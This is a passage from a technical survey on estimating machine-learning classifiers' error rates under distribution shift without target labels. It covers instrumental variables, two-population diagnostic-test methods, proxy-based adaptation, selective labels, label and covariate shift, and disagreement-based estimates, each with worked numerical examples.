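Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a related method that needs only one model. It splits the original data into independent parts, measures the same quantity on each part, and uses the measurements as instruments for one another. They reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that language associated with women's topics drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the estimated effect grew by 50 to 100 percent.

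However, their assumptions define the true quantity as what the model would report on average, so the model's systematic error is zero by definition. If a model always mistakes irony for anger, every split will contain the same mistake. A researcher who wants to remove random noise from a regression may accept this, but systematic mistakes are a large part of what an evaluator needs to measure. Both this method and Espinal Maya's also correct a regression slope, not an error rate.

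Noisy measurements cause a further problem, because the textbook correction for noise divides by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this correction to the correlation between two scores of how difficult an image is for a neural network, separately within each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude. They prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds. In a simulation with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

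### Two classifiers in two populations

Two classifiers are enough if the evaluator has a second population with a different prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Each population gives three free frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The tests must err independently given the disease, and each must have the same error rates in both populations.

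Classifiers 1 and 2 from the earlier example have sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8, and both have a specificity of 0.8. Population A is the one from that example, and population B has a lower prevalence.

| Population | Prevalence (hidden) | Classifier 1 positive | Classifier 2 positive | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.448 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.244 |

Classifier $j$'s positive rate differs between the populations by $\Delta_j = (q_A-q_B)J_j$, where $q$ is the prevalence and $J_j$ the Youden index. Here $\Delta_1$ is 0.21 and $\Delta_2$ is 0.18. Within a population, the covariance of the two classifiers is $c = q(1-q)J_1J_2$, which gives 0.1008 in A and 0.0882 in B. Dividing removes the Youden indices:

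$$\frac{c_A}{\Delta_1\Delta_2} = \frac{q_A(1-q_A)}{(q_A-q_B)^2} = 2.667, \qquad \frac{c_B}{\Delta_1\Delta_2} = \frac{q_B(1-q_B)}{(q_A-q_B)^2} = 2.333.$$

These two equations have two solutions: prevalences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, or 0.4 in A and 0.7 in B. The second solution reverses the classes, and we can rule it out by assuming that classifier 1 is better than chance. Classifier 1's Youden index is then 0.21/0.3 = 0.7, and the sensitivities and specificities follow as before. Its error rate is 0.14 in A and 0.17 in B, because B has more negative items and the classifier is less accurate on those. This method uses the shift between populations to estimate the error rates.

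Hui and Walter applied their method to two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated a prevalence of 3 percent in the first group and 72 percent in the second, and false negative rates of 3.4 percent for Mantoux and 3.1 percent for Tine. An earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found false negative rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but the method assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and both are skin tests. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

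Running $R$ tests in $S$ populations gives $S(2^R-1)$ frequencies and $2R+S$ unknowns. One test never provides enough equations, which is why Donmez and colleagues needed a known prevalence. With three tests, one population is enough, so the error rates can differ between populations.

The method fails if the prevalences are equal, because $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are then both zero, and it is unreliable if they are close. With prevalences of 0.60 and 0.58, $\Delta_1$ would be 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.007 for 10,000 items from each population. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes such a case in a study of a parasite test in African livestock. The researchers had planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations, but the observed prevalences were too similar, so they combined the animals and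 relied on prior information about the tests.

A more serious problem arises if the error rates change with the population. Suppose classifier 1's sensitivity is 0.9 in A but only 0.7 in B, perhaps because A's patients have more advanced disease. In B it now calls 35 percent of items positive, and both classifiers call 19.6 percent positive. The equations still have a solution, but it is wrong:

| | True value in A | True value in B | Estimate |
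|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Classifier 1's error rate in A | 0.14 | – | 0.10 |
| Classifier 1's error rate in B | – | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The estimated sensitivity is higher than the true value in either population. With six equations and six unknowns, the solution fits the frequencies perfectly, so the evaluator can't detect the error from the fit. A third population would add three equations but only one unknown, which would leave two equations for checking the model. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a cattle infection, notes that other researchers have called such models "weakly identifiable", meaning that the results can be very sensitive to wrong assumptions. The study used New Zealand's two main islands as its populations.

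The assumption is easiest to defend when only the share of each class changes and the inputs within a class keep the same distribution. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine-learning classifiers and suggest using separate data centres or regions as populations. If only one population is available, they cluster it into groups of similar items. This makes the assumption harder to defend, because the groups differ in their inputs by design, and a classifier may be less accurate on one group than the other.

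### An instrument in labelled source data

When labelled source data are available, an instrument can help in a different way. In the tutoring example, the truth was $y = 2x + u$, with var(x) = var(u) = 1 and cov(x,u) = 0.5. Suppose a school system predicts scores with least squares, so its model is $2.5x$. The model's error is $y - 2.5x = u - 0.5x$, and its expected squared error on the source is

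$$1 - 2(0.5)(0.5) + 0.25 = 0.75.$$

Suppose the schools start assigning tutoring by lottery, so that $x$ no longer depends on motivation, while both variances stay the same. The covariance term disappears and the risk rises to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. An evaluator can compute this before seeing any new test scores, because the voucher instrument gives the slope of 2, and subtracting $2x$ from the source scores gives $u$ and its variance.

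Unlabelled target data would not have revealed the problem. If the distribution of tutoring hours is unchanged, an evaluator who assumes covariate shift will conclude that the risk is still 0.75. The evaluator would learn that tutoring no longer depends on motivation by finding out how the schools assign it.

In general, let $y = f_0(x) + u$, where $f_0$ is the causal relation that the instrument identifies. The target risk of a fixed model $f$ under squared loss is

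$$R_T = E_T[(f_0(x)-f(x))^2] + 2E_T[(f_0(x)-f(x))\,u] + E_T[u^2].$$

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the first term, as long as $f_0$ stays the same and we know it over their range. Estimating the last term requires an assumption about $u$, such as that its variance has not changed. The middle term is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how $x$ and $u$ are related on the target, where we don't observe $u$. It is zero under the lottery. If we know only that the covariance lies between zero and its old value of 0.5, the risk in the example lies between 0.75 and 1.25.

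*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that fixes the middle term in another way. In this model, $x = Mz + v$, where $z$ is the instrument and $v$ contains the other causes of $x$. Only the distribution of $z$ changes between source and target, and the joint distribution of $u$ and $v$ stays the same. In the tutoring example, $x = 0.5z + v$, and motivation is related to $v$ but not to $z$. If the vouchers become more unequal, so that the variance of $z$ rises from 1 to 5, the variance of $x$ rises from 1 to 2. The covariance between $x$ and $u$ stays at 0.5, so the risk is 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.0.

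Gnecco and colleagues use the model for a different goal, which is to find a predictor whose largest risk over the allowed shifts is as small as possible. The predictor $2x$ shows why instruments help. Its error is $u$, so its risk is 1 however $x$ changes, provided that the variance of $u$ stays the same. The risk of $2.5x$ is lower on the source but grows without limit as the variance of $x$ increases. An evaluator who can replace the predictor therefore has an easier problem than one who must assess the existing predictor.

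Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, also aim to limit the worst-case error. They require the instrument to be fully independent of the residual, not just uncorrelated with it. Independence can identify a relation when the usual moment condition cannot. In one of their examples, $x = zu + \varepsilon$ and $y = x + u$ plus noise, where $z$, $u$, $\varepsilon$ and the noise are independent and have mean zero. The instrument $z$ is uncorrelated with $x$, so every slope satisfies the moment condition. But for any slope other than the correct one, the spread of the residual depends on $z$, so independence rules that slope out. They prove that a version of their estimator minimises the worst-case error when the shifts in the instrument are strong enough, even if the data do not identify the causal relation. This result helps in choosing a model,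 but it does not give a particular model's risk on a particular target distribution.

### Proxies for a hidden cause of the shift

Sometimes the cause of a shift is a hidden variable that affects both inputs and labels. Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, and nobody recorded who belongs to which. A diagnostic model has an error rate of 0.05 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2. Group 2 makes up 20 percent of patients on the source and 60 percent on the target, so the risk rises from 0.09 to 0.17. If only the mix of groups changes, then

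$$R_T = \sum_u q(u)\,R_u,$$

where $q(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the target and $R_u$ is the model's risk in that group.

Assuming covariate shift would give the wrong answer here. Suppose 30 percent of group 1 and 70 percent of group 2 have a symptom, and the model's error rate within each group doesn't depend on it. The share of patients with the symptom rises from 38 percent on the source to 54 percent on the target. Reweighting the source errors by this one feature estimates the risk at only 0.099. The symptom also predicts something different on the target, because a larger share of the patients who have it belong to group 2.

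If the source data recorded the groups, the symptom would be enough to solve the problem. Group 2's target share $q$ satisfies 0.3 + 0.4$q$ = 0.54, so it is 0.6, and the formula gives the correct risk. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows what to do when the groups are hidden in the source data too. The method needs the labelled source data to include a proxy $W$, which depends only on the group and noise, and a concept $C$, such as a physician's summary, through which the input affects the label. Within a group, the input adds no information about the label once the concept is known.

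For patients with the same concept value, the input, the proxy and the label are therefore three conditionally independent views of the hidden group. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover the proxy's distribution in each group from an eigendecomposition like Hu's. They then estimate how inputs and labels are distributed in each group and use the unlabelled target inputs to find the target's mix of groups. The order of the groups is unknown, but it doesn't affect the result because the formula sums over all of them. The true label was observed on the source, so there is no need to work out which class is which.

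Their main result for discrete variables requires that:

- the input and the proxy each have at least as many possible values as there are groups
- the matrices in the calculation have a rank of at least the number of groups
- the label's distribution differs between groups at each concept value
- every group on the target also occurs on the source

Under these conditions, the source data and the target inputs identify the full relation between input and label on the target. This is enough to compute any fixed model's risk under any loss.

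### Several source domains

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids recovering the groups. One version uses several labelled source domains instead of a concept, and needs the proxy in both the source and the target. For example, the proxy could be whether a patient lives in a certain district, if 20 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 2 live there.

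| | Group 2's share (hidden) | Patients in the district | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Target | 0.6 | 0.56 | Unknown |

The district share and the error rate both depend linearly on the hidden mix, so the error rate changes linearly with the district share. Each 0.12 increase in the district share adds 0.04 to the error rate, so the target's error rate is 0.17. We can calculate this without knowing which patients belong to group 2 or how well the district predicts membership in it.

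Tsai and colleagues call the function that connects the proxy to the outcome a bridge function. They estimate it separately for each input value to predict the label there. With discrete variables, they need at least as many source domains, and at least as many proxy values, as hidden groups. The domains must also differ enough in their mixes of hidden groups. If both hospitals had the same mix, they would give a single point, and many lines would pass through it.

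For continuous variables, they replace the rank condition with a completeness condition. In the version with concepts, it requires that if a function $g$ of the hidden variable $U$ satisfies

$$E[g(U)\mid x,c] = 0 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } c,$$

then $g(U)$ is zero. In other words, any change in the distribution of the hidden variable must affect something that the evaluator can observe. When the hidden variable is continuous and only several source domains are available, the corresponding condition can fail. Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which a wrong bridge function fits every source domain perfectly and still fails on a new one. Adding more domains only moves the problem to a later one, unless the functions are smooth. Their method nevertheless worked in experiments with a continuous hidden variable and only two source domains.

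The method identifies the expected label at each input on the target. For a binary label, this is the probability that the label is positive, so the evaluator can compute a fixed classifier's error rate from it. For a continuous label, the expected label isn't enough to compute the squared error, which also depends on how much labels vary around it. With several source domains, an evaluator can avoid this problem by using the model's loss as the outcome instead of the label, as in the table.

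Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, prove a result for targets where only the proxy is observed. They estimate a causal effect, meaning how the outcome would be distributed if someone set a treatment to a chosen value for everyone. This is not the risk of a predictor. But the same algebra gives the risk under their assumptions:

$$R_T = R(E)\,P(W\mid E)^{\dagger}\,Q(W).$$

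$R(E)$ lists the model's risk in each source domain, $P(W\mid E)$ contains the proxy's distribution in each source domain, and $Q(W)$ is the proxy's distribution on the target. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to non-square matrices. The rank of $P(W\mid E)$ must equal the number of hidden groups. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show with a counterexample that the causal effect they study is generally not identified when their own rank condition fails.

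A proxy may also fail to distinguish some groups. Suppose there is a group 3 with an error rate of 0.5, whose members are as likely to live in the district as those of group 2. If 40 percent of the target's patients are in group 1 and 30 percent are in each of the other two, the district share is still 0.56. The line still gives an error rate of 0.17, but the true rate is 0.245.

Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, treat groups that the proxy cannot distinguish as one class. They prove that several domains can identify the best predictor for the target if the domains mix these classes in sufficiently different ways. This condition is weaker than completeness because the evaluator no longer has to distinguish every value of the hidden variable. However, they also assume that all hidden differences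 that matter for the outcome are between classes. Group 3 violates this assumption, which they acknowledge nobody can test directly. They suggest an indirect check. If a better proxy or more varied domains provide more independent information without improving predictions on the target, the proxy may be missing something relevant.

### Labels that exist only for some cases

So far, every item in the source data had a label. But a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a diagnosis may require a test that only some patients receive. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

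Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine selective labelling with covariate shift. They assume that the decision to obtain a label depends only on recorded features, and they divide each labelled item's importance weight by its probability of being labelled. Suppose 80 percent of source patients are young and 20 percent are old, while 30 percent of target patients are young and 70 percent are old. Doctors test 20 percent of the young and 80 percent of the old, and the model's error rate is 0.05 for the young and 0.20 for the old.

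| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Average over labelled source patients | 0.125 |
| Corrected for selective testing only | 0.080 |
| Corrected for testing and covariate shift | 0.155 |

The last figure is the true target risk. Correcting only for selective testing moves the estimate further from it. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and every kind found in the target must also occur in the source. In experiments with intensive-care records, the method's estimates were closer to the target risk than estimates that corrected for only one of the two problems.

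These weights give the wrong answer if decisions depend on something unrecorded, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. An instrument can then help. Ulichney and Coston cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) for using differences between decision-makers to correct for selection. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 percent while a strict one approves 60 percent. Their applicants are alike on average, so the officer's leniency affects who gets a label but is unrelated to who would repay.

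Suppose the lenient officer approves 90 percent of applicants, and the model is wrong on 15 percent of those approved. These errors make up 13.5 percent of all that officer's applicants. The 10 percent who were not approved have no outcome, so the model's error rate over all applicants lies between 0.135 and 0.235. If the strict officer approves 60 percent and the model is wrong on 10 percent of those approved, the same calculation gives a range from 0.06 to 0.46. The lenient officer's range is narrower because fewer outcomes are missing, and if an officer approved everyone, we could calculate the error rate exactly.

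Comparing the officers also shows how the model performs on borderline applicants. If the lenient officer would approve everyone whom the strict one approves, the model's error rate on the 30 percent of applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve is (0.135 − 0.06)/0.3 = 0.25. If the applicants whom both officers would reject are at least as hard to predict as this group, the overall error rate is at least 0.16. Random assignment alone doesn't justify that assumption, because the rejected applicants could be easy cases who would almost certainly default.

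## What do labels from before the shift add?

Source labels show how often the model was wrong and on which items. To estimate the target risk from them, an evaluator must assume that something about the source still holds on the target, and different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data.

Suppose a clinic predicts pneumonia from one symptom, and its model calls a patient positive if the patient has a cough. In the source data, doctors diagnosed every patient, and half had pneumonia. Out of every 100 patients:

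| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Cough (positive call) | 45 | 10 |
| No cough (negative call) | 5 | 40 |

The model's sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity is 0.8 and its risk is 0.15. Some months later, 41 percent of patients have a cough, and nobody has diagnosed them yet.

If a cough is as strong a sign of pneumonia as before, 10/55 of the positive calls and 5/45 of the negative calls are wrong, so the risk is 0.41 × 10/55 + 0.59 × 5/45 = 0.14. But if patients with pneumonia and patients without it each cough as often as before, the prevalence must have fallen to 0.3, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17. The risk has fallen under the first assumption and risen under the second, and the unlabelled data fit both. Garg and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions in which these two assumptions lead to different errors for every classifier.

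### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The estimate of 0.14 assumes covariate shift, in which the relation between input and label stays the same. Importance weighting then gives the target risk:

$$R_T = E_S[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the input's frequencies on the source and the target. The estimate approaches the true risk as the sample grows if the assumption holds, every target input can also occur on the source, and the weights are correct.

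However, large weights make the estimate noisy. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of labelled items is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. In the earlier example with night photographs, the effective number is only about 40 for 1,000 source images. Small changes in many features have a similar effect. If 20 independent yes-or-no features each go from 50 percent to 70 percent "yes", the effective number for 1,000 source items is about 51.

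The weights also give a wrong answer when the relation between input and label changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how a software fault can cause this. In its example, a music streaming service predicts which customers will leave, and those who listen less are more likely to leave. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less or because a failed database join replaces their activity with zeros. In the second case, many customers with zero recorded activity are still active and likely to stay.

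*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compares importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each target item with a source item and assumes both have the same label. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which measures accuracy on the positive class on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
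|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both changes happen together, assuming that performance hasn't changed is more accurate than either method. The recorded features alone don't show which change occurred, but an evaluator who can inspect the data pipeline may be able to tell.

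The covariate shift assumption often fails even in carefully controlled studies. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They used each site's results to predict those of other sites, adjusting for differences in characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their prediction intervals contained the other site's result less often than they should have.

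On a standardised scale, the unexplained part of the shift was often smaller than the shift in the recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues used this pattern to build intervals that were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones. They limit the result to sites that differ in many small, accidental ways, and warn that it may fail if, for example, one site recruits students and another middle-aged people. Their studies mostly estimated treatment effects, so the pattern may not hold for a classifier's risk.

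### Label shift and the confusion matrix

The estimate of 0.17 assumes label shift, in which the share of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) argues that this assumption is reasonable when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia, so the covariate shift assumption fails, but the disease may still cause the same symptoms.

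Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source items that have label $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Let $w_j$ be class $j$'s share of the target divided by its share of the source. Under label shift, the share of target items that the classifier assigns to class $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j.$$

Each of these equations is a moment condition that needs no target labels. For the clinic, they are 0.41 = 0.45$w_1$ + 0.10$w_0$ and 0.59 = 0.05$w_1$ + 0.40$w_0$. Solving them gives $w_1$ = 0.6 and $w_0$ = 1.4, and so a prevalence of 0.3. Reweighting the two kinds of source error gives a risk of 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 1.4 = 0.17. This method takes the accuracy from the source and solves for the prevalence, whereas Donmez and colleagues took the prevalence as known and solved for the accuracy. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar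 estimator in 1966.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as $C$ is invertible and every class on the target also occurs on the source. Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, up to a logarithmic factor. Unlike the bound for the three-view method, their bound grows with the size of the shift, because it depends on the weights. It also grows with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $C$ and is zero if the classifier can't distinguish two of the classes. With two classes, the prevalence estimate involves dividing by the Youden index, so an error of 0.01 in the positive rate changes the estimate by 0.014 when the index is 0.7, but by 0.1 when it is 0.1.

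The estimate can be badly wrong if the classifier's sensitivity changes. Suppose a new strain of pneumonia causes a cough in only 70 percent of cases, while the prevalence is 0.3. The positive rate is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The method still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9, so it estimates the prevalence at 0.15/0.7 = 0.21 and the risk at about 0.18. The true risk is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.23. The estimate is a weighted average of the source error rates for the two classes, 0.1 and 0.2, so no positive rate could have produced 0.23.

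A change in sensitivity can also hide a change in prevalence. If the new strain raises the prevalence from 0.5 to 0.7, the positive rate stays at 0.55. The evaluator sees no change and reports a risk of 0.15, but the true risk is 0.27.

The classifier's outputs provide only as many equations as there are unknowns, so they can't reveal this mistake, but other features can. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source items and comparing their inputs with the target inputs. Suppose 60 percent of pneumonia patients and 20 percent of others have a fever, on both the source and the target. The estimated prevalence of 0.21 implies that 29 percent of target patients have a fever, while the true prevalence of 0.3 implies 32 percent. A large enough sample would reveal the difference. Like the Sargan–Hansen test, this check would miss the problem if the new strain also made fever rarer among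 pneumonia patients, weakening it as a sign of the disease by the same proportion as the classifier's output.

Later methods use the classifier's probabilities instead of only its decisions. The expectation-maximisation method starts from the source prevalence, adjusts each item's probability to the current estimate of the target prevalence, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats. For example, a patient's probability of 0.6 at a prevalence of 0.5 becomes 0.39 at a prevalence of 0.3. This method has usually been more accurate than inverting the confusion matrix, but it needs correct probabilities for every class.

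*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) weakens that requirement. Its method first counts the labels of the items on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, adjusts each prediction to the class shares counted so far, and adds the most probable label to the count. The method was consistently more accurate than expectation-maximisation on images of digits and everyday objects, but the shifts in those tests were simulated.

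Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the approach to continuous labels, for which there is no confusion matrix. Under label shift, they can estimate without target labels any quantity $\theta$ that satisfies a moment condition $E_T[U(y,x,\theta)] = 0$ on the target. This $\theta$ is the risk when $U = \ell(f(x),y) - \theta$. An earlier method by the same researchers requires a guess at how the label distribution changed. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate in large samples but can make it very noisy. The new method estimates the change from the data and achieves the smallest possible variance in large samples.

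### When labels and features shift together

Two equally large groups of people may each have a disease prevalence of 50% on the source, but on the target, prevalence may be higher in one group and lower in the other. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) assume that label shift holds separately within each recorded group, and prove that this assumption identifies the target risk without target labels.

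| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Target prevalence (hidden) | Target positive rate | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Group 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Solving for each group's prevalence gives the correct overall risk of 0.195. Ignoring the groups and applying one correction to everyone gives 0.172.

The evaluator may not know which feature defines the relevant groups. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) calls this situation sparse joint shift. The label and a few features $x_I$ can change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given $x_I$ and the label, stays the same. This includes label shift, where $x_I$ is empty, and covariate shift caused by only a few features.

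The target distribution is identified if the remaining features have sufficiently different distributions for different labels. More precisely, for any set of features that the evaluator might suspect, the features outside both that set and the true set $x_I$ must have distributions that are linearly independent across labels. This can't hold when more than half of the features are allowed to shift, because the two sets may together include every feature.

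The method, called SEES, searches for weights that depend on the label and only a few features, and that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. In one test on Covid-19 records, Chen and colleagues raised the share of people who tested positive from 40 to 50 percent among younger people and from 40 to 80 percent among older people. SEES correctly found that age had shifted and estimated a change in accuracy of 16.7 percentage points, close to the true 15.5. The method of Lipton and colleagues estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, a standard covariate-shift method, estimated 1.6.

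They also tested the methods on real shifts between states and between years. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
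| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

When only the label shares changed, SEES was slightly less accurate than the label-shift method, because it had more to estimate. Its errors also tended to grow with the number of shifted features.

Amoukou and colleagues reweight the source data so that chosen averages match those on the target. Among all reweightings that do this, they pick the one closest to the original data. This approach avoids estimating the full ratio between the two distributions. Each source item gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\xi^{\top}\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ lists the quantities whose averages must match and $\xi$ is fitted to make them match. They divide each feature and the model's output into ten bins and match the share of items in each bin. Across several kinds of shift in tabular data, their error estimates were 30 to 70 percent better than those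 of earlier methods.

The choice of averages matters. If half of the target items have the value −2 and half have 2, a source with values of −1 and 1 has the same mean, but a classifier with a threshold of 1.5 treats the two differently. Amoukou and colleagues prove that, if $\Phi$ can represent every possible pattern of disagreement between two models of the kind under study, the error of the estimate is at most

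$$\lambda = \min_h\,[R_{P^*}(h) + R_T(h)],$$

where $P^*$ is the reweighted source and $h$ ranges over those models. This is small only if some single model does well on both distributions. An evaluator can't compute $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes a target risk.

Factorizable joint shift is a different way to combine the two basic assumptions. It requires the frequency of each combination of input $x$ and label $y$ to change by a factor $h(x)\,g(y)$. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, for continuous labels as well as for classes. Under this more general assumption, source data and target inputs are no longer enough to identify the shift.

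In the clinic example, for almost any change in the relative frequency of the two labels, we can choose $h$ so that exactly 41 percent of patients have a cough. The risk can therefore be anything from 0.14 to just under 0.59. At the upper end, almost everyone at the clinic has pneumonia, so nearly all of the negative calls are wrong. If we knew from an outside source that the prevalence was 0.3, the risk would have to be 0.17.

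### Confidence thresholds

Other methods rely on patterns observed in trained neural networks. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source items below it equals the source error rate. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 percent of source images and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10 percent of all source images, so the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 23 percent of target images, the method estimates a target error rate of 23 percent. The source images below the threshold don't have to be the misclassified ones, since only the two shares need to match.

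The method implicitly assumes that the same threshold works on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple setting with two features, one that always predicts the label and one that is only correlated with it. If only the correlation changes, the estimate approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. If the reliable feature instead takes a narrower range of values on the target, the method can overestimate the accuracy. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks on real images.

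### Disagreement between training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. The two networks disagreed on about as many unlabelled test images as each got wrong. If both networks have error rate $e$, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to $2e$. In most of the paper's tests, the error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

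Calibration explains why the disagreement rate matches the error rate. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two are equal on average if the collection of training runs is calibrated on the target. Suppose that, for some group of images, 80 percent of runs answer "cat" and 20 percent answer "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80 percent of these images show cats and the rest show dogs, the runs are calibrated on this group, and a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only half of the images show cats, the error rate is 0.5, but the disagreement rate is still 0.32.

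If two binary classifiers each had an error rate of 0.1 and their errors were independent given the label, they would disagree on 18 percent of items, not 10 percent. An evaluator who saw 10 percent disagreement and assumed independence would estimate an error rate of only 0.053. Two runs of one network are therefore a poor choice for two of the classifiers in the three-classifier method.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is nearly circular. The expected disagreement equals the error rate implied by the runs' combined probabilities, so it matches the true error rate if those probabilities are right on average. Checking this on the target requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as the runs disagree more, even on data from the source distribution,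 so the method becomes less reliable as the error it predicts rises. Jiang and colleagues added the point about circularity to the final version of their paper.

They had also tested the method under shift, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks first trained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched the error rate except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

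### Agreement lines and worst-case critics

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a pattern across many networks instead of comparing two runs. When researchers plot the networks' target accuracies against their source accuracies, the points often lie close to a straight line. Plotting the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way often gives a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can measure agreement without labels, then use the agreement line to predict target accuracy from source accuracy. For example, if pairs that agree on 80 percent of source items agree on 60 percent of target items, and pairs that agree on 90 percent agree on 75 percent, the slope is 1.5. A network with a source accuracy of 92 percent should then have a target accuracy of about 78 percent.

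The evaluator can check whether the agreement points form a line, and should not use the method if they don't. This check can't show whether the accuracy points lie on the same line, because a change in the correct labels could change accuracy without changing any agreement rate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the matching slope and intercept are specific to neural networks, so the method could fail for other kinds of model. The paper found the pattern across many networks and benchmarks but does not claim it is universal.

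*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) aims for an upper bound on the error instead of an estimate. It trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source:

$$\Delta(f,h) = P_T(f(x)\neq h(x)) - P_S(f(x)\neq h(x)).$$

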